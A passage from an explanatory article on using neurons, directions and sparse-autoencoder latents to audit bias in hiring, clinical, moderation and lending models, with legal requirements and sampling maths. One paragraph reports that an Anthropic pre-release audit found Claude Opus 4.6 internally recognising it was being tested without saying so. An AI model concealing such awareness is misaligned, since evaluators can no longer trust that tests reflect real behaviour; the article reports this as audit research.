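
v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages 1, so the midpoint is 2. The formula sets a CV's value to 2, whether it started at 2.7 or 1.2. Later layers then can't use this direction to distinguish the applicants. The researchers applied this edit to every word in every layer. Setting the value to zero instead worked for two of the models, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

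After the change, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when the only hint of race was a college. In that test, the researchers removed identifying details and added membership of an alumni network, either for Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or for Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the Howard and Morehouse alumni, and using the direction derived from the invented texts shrank that gap too. This is fairly good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race, though Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges also differ in prestige.

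The change had side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted for interview when the prompt contained realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
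| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the less favoured half of the candidates would raise the average acceptance rate by 6 points, or by about 12 if race and sex each had a gap that large. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the model probably became more lenient in general, which an employer would want to know before using the fix.

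This method did not require a monosemantic unit. The race direction may well include other differences between the groups in the invented texts, such as assumptions about income. It only had to carry enough of the racial signal that neutralising it would shrink the gap in interview rates, which the researchers could check.

Karvonen and Marks tried sparse autoencoders in a small side study. Models seemed to show more bias in later, realistic tests when more of the latents that most influenced their decisions were related to race or gender. But the study covered few models, depended on many choices by the researchers, and couldn't consistently predict which warnings against bias would fail. Karvonen and Marks draw no strong conclusion from it.

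### A latent for race in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) relied much more on individual units. They ran two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, on a hospital's discharge summaries and used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. For every summary, they recorded each latent's highest value, then trained a probe on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white.

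The most predictive latent in each model was described as relating to African-American ethnicity. Given a random Black patient and a random white patient, this latent alone ranks them correctly 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the latent must often have been responding to something else.

In the smaller model, the passages that activated the feature most strongly mentioned the words "Black" and "African-American", as one would expect, and conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. They also mentioned cocaine use, gunshot wounds, prison and a fight with the police. The larger model had similar associations.

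The auditor learns that the model associates cocaine with Black patients only because the latent fires on mentions of cocaine as well as mentions of race. A latent that fired only on explicit mentions of race would have passed most tests of monosemanticity, but it would not have exposed this association. One could also say that the latent represents a single concept, "signs that the patient is Black", and that the model has learned a prejudiced version of it.

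Other latents had labels that were misleading for hospital texts. One was publicly described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the summaries it fired for heart-valve replacements. Another was labelled as being about highways, but it responded to words such as "bypass" and related to blood vessels. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions based on the hospital texts, and auditors in other specialised fields would be wise to do the same.

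Researchers tested whether the race latent affected the model's answers by raising its value while the model read 500 summaries of hospital stays and answered whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising latents associated with white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The explanations that followed the answers never gave race as a reason.

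Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race, but the evidence does not establish that. The latent also activates on text about fights with the police, so raising it may have suggested violence directly. They also used a formula that rewarded "Yes" answers to choose how far to raise it, which probably exaggerated the effect. The experiment shows that the latent can influence the answer, but not how much a patient's race influences it in ordinary use.

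### When removing the latent did little

Removing the latent, by setting it to zero, worked well in a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. They then tried either removing the latent or adding a warning against stereotypes to the prompt.

| Condition (model) | Black patients, no change | With a warning | With the latent at zero |
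|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The result was different on more realistic tasks, in which the models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a case and decided whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical texts, which is a much cleaner test of the effect of race than raising the latent.

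Race changed the score in all five combinations of task and model. The largest difference was 0.51, for fibroids, which would move a 50% probability to about 62%. Fibroids are more common among Black women, but the models' task was to look for evidence in each patient's own history. On pain medication, the larger model was less likely to answer "Yes" for Black patients, while the smaller one was more likely to do so.

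This time the researchers set every latent they could find for race or ethnicity to zero, seven in one model and nine in the other. The gap didn't change in three of the five cases, but it fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Removing such latents from five layers at once didn't help either. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and raised the scores of white patients.

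Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more spread out and more entangled with medical concepts when a model reasons about a real case. Some of the racial signal may also have been in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A repair that targets named latents works only if those latents contain nearly all of the trait and little else, which was not true here.

Karvonen and Marks succeeded with directions, but that doesn't establish that directions work and latents don't. They edited every layer of larger models and studied hiring, and neither study tested the other's method on its own task. The results for warnings in the prompt also differed. Warnings did better than latents on hospital notes but failed in realistic hiring tests. The clinical prompts were fairly short, so the warning might also stop working if a hospital added its own policies and instructions.

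### Neurons that flag harmful text

Content moderators often need to detect a new kind of harmful post before anyone has labelled the examples needed to train a probe. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a language model's neurons could be used instead.

An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the model's output. The neurons then served as detectors without further training. They generally found harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers.

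This method depends more on what a neuron means than the hiring study did. If someone chooses a neuron because it is described as detecting threats, that description has to be roughly right. The neuron doesn't have to be strictly monosemantic, but every extra meaning can cause false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct flags when harmful posts are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 posts are threats and 200 are reports of boxing matches. A neuron that fires only for 9 of the threats and 150 of the boxing reports catches most of the threats, but about 94% of the posts it flags are harmless.

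False alarms depend on what makes a neuron fire, so Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is little reassurance here.

The second use is closer to an audit. Many developers start from an openly available model and train it further for their own purpose. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after such training, and used the comparison to build auditing methods that start from the model's weights, so an auditor doesn't need to guess which inputs will trigger the behaviour. The auditor again relies on descriptions to understand what has changed, but the comparison itself would work on neurons with several meanings.

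A comparison with the original model can reveal only what the extra training changed. The Gemma models showed racial gaps without any further training by the researchers. If an employer adapted one of these models for hiring and the gap stayed the same, the comparison would not reveal it.

### What banks have published

Banks have specialist teams that check models before use, because a faulty one can cost money or treat customers unfairly, a danger they call model risk. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) proposes using sparse autoencoders for these checks. Tatsat and Shater are in the quantitative analytics team at Barclays, though they write that their views aren't necessarily the bank's.

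They argue that older techniques, such as estimating how much income or debt contributed to a loan decision, don't reveal the computation inside the model. An autoencoder could show an auditor which concepts were active, and the bank could then suppress the unwanted ones. They test autoencoders on Google's Gemma and other techniques on the older GPT-2. The applications include credit risk, bias, market sentiment, trading and false statements by the model.

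The proposal depends explicitly on monosemantic units. Tatsat and Shater accept that neurons mix concepts, and they want each latent, ideally, to correspond to one concept. An AI system labels each latent after reading the texts that activate it most, which is the same kind of labeling that mislabeled heart valves as car repairs. Even an accurate label might not explain a decision. In one of their illustrations, a question about the capital of France activates latents for the Eiffel Tower and wine. Those are reasonable associations, but wine is presumably not why the model answers "Paris". A latent for a customer's nationality could similarly be active in a loan decision without being the reason for it.

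Tatsat and Shater believed they were the first to apply such methods in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed using them in financial services. They describe the methods in their paper as "not yet widely adopted". Tatsat has since presented the case for them at a data science conference (Bochman, 2026, *Beyond the black box*), and in October 2026 the two appeared on a trade publication's podcast to discuss a method for monitoring AI (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*). Academic researchers have taken up the same tools. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses Google's ready-made autoencoders for Gemma-2 9B, partly because they let finance researchers study a model without retraining it.

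For a bank's auditors, the most useful result is a warning from *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), which examines language models that read long financial documents and then make a judgement. Before looking at any results, the study selected 24 latents that were more active on sentences about risk than on other sentences. It then added up their activity at two points in the text: where the model read an important fact and where it made its decision.

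At the first point, the latents were about 60 times as active as in a neutral document when the text was 2,000 tokens long, and about 30 times as active at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the decision, they were equally active in both kinds of document, even at lengths where the fact changed the model's behaviour.

A checker might conclude from the first point alone that the model had used the risk in reaching its answer, when it may only have detected it in the text, or from the second alone that the risk had not affected the answer, when in fact it had. The autoencoders explained 65 to 78% of the variance in the activations, so the missing signal may lie in the unexplained variance or in latents outside the chosen 24. The test used only the total of the 24 latents, so it didn't need any of them to be monosemantic, and better labels for them would not have solved the problem.

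### Research models and systems in use

None of these hiring, clinical, moderation or finance studies audits the internals of a deployed classifier. Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models that employers could buy, but they could change the activations only in open ones, and they wrote the prompts themselves. Their tests also left out most of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions in most cases. Ahsan and Wallace used real patients' notes, but the models weren't making decisions about those patients. The published Barclays experiments use open models, and a bank that rents a closed model from a supplier can't inspect its activations without the supplier's help.

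Anthropic has gone further with its own systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Lindsey describes similar work on Claude's attacks on real computer systems. Both investigations examined the conduct of a general assistant, and the investigators worked for the company that made it. To examine a hiring or lending decision this way, an outside auditor would need the same access to the model, along with the employer's or bank's actual prompt and a sample of its real applications.

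## Whether feature-level evidence meets what audits and laws require

Few employers or banks will voluntarily give an outsider their model, prompts and applications, so it matters what the law can make them hand over. Most rules on classifiers concern how well a system works, how it treats different groups, or why it refused a particular person. None of the rules in this table requires anyone to interpret a neuron or a latent.

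| Rule | What someone must provide | Applies from | Evidence about units |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency | Information that lets an organisation interpret the system's output | 2 December 2027 (hiring, lending) or 2 August 2028 (medical devices) | Useful |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Staff who can understand, question and override the system | The same dates | Useful if the labels are right |
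| EU AI Act, individual explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear | Useful only for checking the explanation |
| EU data protection law | Which personal data the company used, and how | Already applies | Useful only for checking the explanation |
| US credit rules | The main reasons for a refusal | Already apply | Useful only for checking the reasons |
| New York City hiring rules | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Already apply | Beside the point |

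### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats some systems as "high-risk" because of their use, such as hiring or credit assessment, and others because they are part of a regulated product. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group. Content moderation is in neither group, so a high-stakes classifier isn't always high-risk in the legal sense.

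The duties for hiring and lending systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. It also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring classifier in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years by making no significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

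The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and finished only one standard, on quality management. The unfinished standards might specify how a provider can show that a classifier is transparent enough.

The law is general. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, report how the system performs for particular groups. They must also describe any features of the system that help explain its output, but only "where applicable",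 so a provider whose classifier has no such features may have little to add.

A provider that knew ink in photographs caused false alarms would have to say so in the instructions, however it found out. Inspecting the classifier's units might reveal such a problem, but testing the classifier on photographs with and without ink would provide better evidence for them, because it would also show how many extra false alarms to expect.

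*Article 14* requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output with the tools available, and override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A screen that listed the most influential units could help with most of this. But if it showed "irregular border" for a smooth mole with ink beside it, a doctor might trust the false alarm more than if the screen had shown only the score.

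Checking for racial bias usually requires knowing people's race, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The 2026 amendment lets more developers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. Access to such data could easily matter more than access to neurons for an auditor who wants to compare groups or train a probe for race.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

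Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that seriously affect them. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device, so a patient generally couldn't use it to question a skin classifier.

It is unclear whether this right already applies. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the amendment did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply to hiring and lending until December 2027.

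An older right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may matter more for now. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, and AlgoSoc explains that the AI Act's right is relevant only where the GDPR's doesn't apply. In 2025 the EU's highest court considered what a company must provide under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

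The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), says the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, neither is a detailed description of every step.

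A list of units would probably fail this test, because an entry such as "Latent 2,113, unstable income, −0.8" wouldn't tell a customer which data had mattered. A statement such as "We would have accepted you if your monthly income had been €200 higher" is much more useful, and a company can work it out by changing the income and rerunning the model.

However, the explanation must describe what the company did. As Rudin argued about COMPAS, a simple model fitted to a classifier's answers may rely on different inputs from the classifier. Evidence about units could help an auditor catch an explanation that cites the wrong inputs, but so could changing the classifier's inputs and checking whether its answers change.

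### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every main reason. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

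The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Payment record | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 51 | 16 |

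The lender would give length of residence first, then payment record.

Finding the reasons for a denial is easy with a scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. A neural network may combine the factors before it reaches a score, so a lender might apply the same method to units in the last layer. Suppose the largest shortfall comes from a unit labelled "moves often" that also responds to irregular pay. An applicant who has lived at the same address for twenty years but works irregular shifts might then receive a letter that gives length of residence as a reason, which would break the rule that stated reasons must be accurate. The lender could catch the mistake by changing the length of residence in the application and running the network again.

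In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued guidance on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on its sample list of reasons if those reasons weren't the real ones. It withdrew the guidance from both years in May 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). But the commentary, which includes the duty to give accurate reasons, was still on its website in August 2026, so lenders that use AI still have to find out what their models relied on.

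A later change to Regulation B may affect audits more. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule has expressly excluded the "effects test" since 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others. The consumer-law publisher NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change guts the CFPB's work on fair lending. If a gap in outcomes no longer establishes a violation of Regulation B, evidence that a model represents and uses applicants' sex could become more valuable. But the hiring model with ten harmless-looking words had no unit for sex, and a lending model could work the same way.

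### Counting selections in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer has to publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

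If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

The auditor needs only the tool's results, not access to its units. But a good ratio doesn't show that the tool ignores sex. Suppose 60% of the women and 50% of the men who apply are well qualified, and the tool marks women down until it selects 50% of each. The ratio of their selection rates is 1.0, although the tool has rejected qualified women because of their sex. An auditor could probably detect this by giving the tool the same CVs with different names, which doesn't require access to the units either.

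### Who gets to look inside

Outside auditors often can't inspect a model's individual units. Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania, who co-wrote a book on AI audits, defines such audits as done "without direct access to the internals" of the system being audited (quoted in Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*).

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access, which includes a model's weights and activations, lets them calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would cause a failure, retrain the model to bring out hidden behaviour, and study its internal workings. The paper also recommends giving auditors information about training and deployment, including the developer's own test results.

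On the evidence so far, auditors have better reasons to want white-box access than to read neurons one at a time. The case for access doesn't depend on single units having clear meanings. The heat maps that highlighted letters on chest X-rays needed the network's gradients, and Karvonen and Marks could repair hiring models only where they could edit the activations.

Developers object to giving auditors the weights because they are trade secrets. They also worry that someone who steals a moderation classifier could privately test harmful posts against it until one gets through. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without downloading the weights, or having them work at a secure site under legal agreements.

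With a simple classifier, the developer could compromise by giving the auditor less than full access. If the last layer has 2,048 neurons and the classifier produces one score, the developer could hand over 2,048 weights, one constant, and the last layer's activations for the auditor's own photographs. The auditor could then calculate each neuron's contribution and the effect of ablating any of them, and could train probes or a sparse autoencoder. The rest of the network would stay secret. But the auditor couldn't investigate earlier layers and would have to trust that the activations were genuine. Checking that they produce the right scores wouldn't prove they were, since a dishonest developer could invent activations that do.

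The law gives public authorities more access than it gives private auditors. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order access to the systems it directly supervises and appoint outside auditors to help. This power doesn't help an auditor hired by a hospital, who must get access through the contract.

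### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the developer agrees, and the auditor labels 300 neurons chosen at random from the 2,048 in the last layer. None seems to respond to a shortcut. If a share p of the neurons do respond to shortcuts, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is about

(1 − p)^300

If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen neurons from a layer of 2,048, the chance of finding no faulty ones is 22% if 0.5% of the layer is faulty, and 4.9% if 1% is. Finding none therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty neurons at about 1%, or about 20 neurons. The bound falls only to 18 when the calculation accounts for the auditor never picking the same neuron twice. To be 95% sure that no neuron in the layer is faulty, the auditor would have to examine 1,946 of them.

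This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty neuron in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share s of them, the formula becomes (1 − sp)^300, and the bound grows:

| Share of faulty neurons recognised | Upper bound on the faulty share | Neurons out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 20 |
| 75% | 1.3% | 27 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 41 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 102 |
| 0% | None | No limit |

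The last row is plausible. If none of the auditor's photographs contains ink, the auditor won't recognise an ink neuron, and 300 clean labels don't limit how many ink neurons the network could have. An auditor could estimate s by planting shortcuts in a copy of the network and counting how many of the resulting neurons a colleague finds, but planted faults may be easier to recognise than real ones.

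False positives can make a perfect result suspicious. If the labelling method wrongly flags 2% of sound neurons, it should flag about six out of 300. Even if all 300 were sound, the chance of no flags would be only 0.2%. Someone who reports none has probably dismissed some flags or used a method that flags hardly anything.

The bound also treats all neurons as equally important. Suppose only one neuron in the layer responds to ink, and it adds 3 to the score of every inked mole. A random sample of 300 will miss it 85% of the time. Twenty faulty neurons that each add 0.01 would do much less harm, since together they could change only decisions where the score is close to the threshold.

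It makes sense for an auditor to start with the neurons that contribute most to individual decisions, particularly false alarms and close calls. Averaging contributions over all photographs can hide neurons that have a large effect on a few of them. If ink appears in 1% of photographs, a neuron that adds 3 to the score only when ink appears has an average contribution of 0.03, and ranks below one that adds 0.1 to the score of every photograph.

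Even then, the unexamined neurons can change the sign of a score. Suppose the absolute values of the contributions to one mole's score add up to 12, and the neurons the auditor has examined account for 90% of that. The others could still add as much as 1.2, enough to move a score from −1 to +0.2.

### What an audit report should state

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* concludes that readers can interpret an audit properly only if they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* also calls for better norms for reporting claims about single-meaning units. For an audit of a skin classifier, a useful report might contain entries like these, with invented results:

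| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Weights and activations of the last layer only, supplied by the developer |
| Criterion of monosemanticity | One description predicts a neuron's activity on new photographs, at weak as well as strong activations |
| Data | 5,000 photographs from two hospitals, 240 of them with ink and 12 with a ruler |
| Baseline | 61% of neurons met the criterion, against 22% in the same network with random weights |
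| Causal test | Washing ink off 60 moles lowered the score by 3.0 on average, and by 0.4 with neuron 17 held fixed |
| Share of the decision explained | With all unnamed neurons held at their averages, 91% of decisions stayed the same, but only 64% of close calls did |
| Not examined | 1,748 neurons, all earlier layers, combinations of neurons, tattoos, and patients under 18 |

The baseline matters because descriptions can fit even a network that has learned nothing. In the causal test, holding neuron 17 fixed removes 2.6 points of ink's 3.0-point effect, so most of the effect, but not all, goes through that neuron. The named neurons reproduce most decisions, but the figure for close calls suggests they aren't a reliable explanation of borderline diagnoses. The audit can't establish much about rulers from only 12 photographs of them.

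The report should also identify the exact version of the classifier. After the developer retrains it, neuron 17 may respond to something else, and ink may affect the output through a neuron the auditor never examined.
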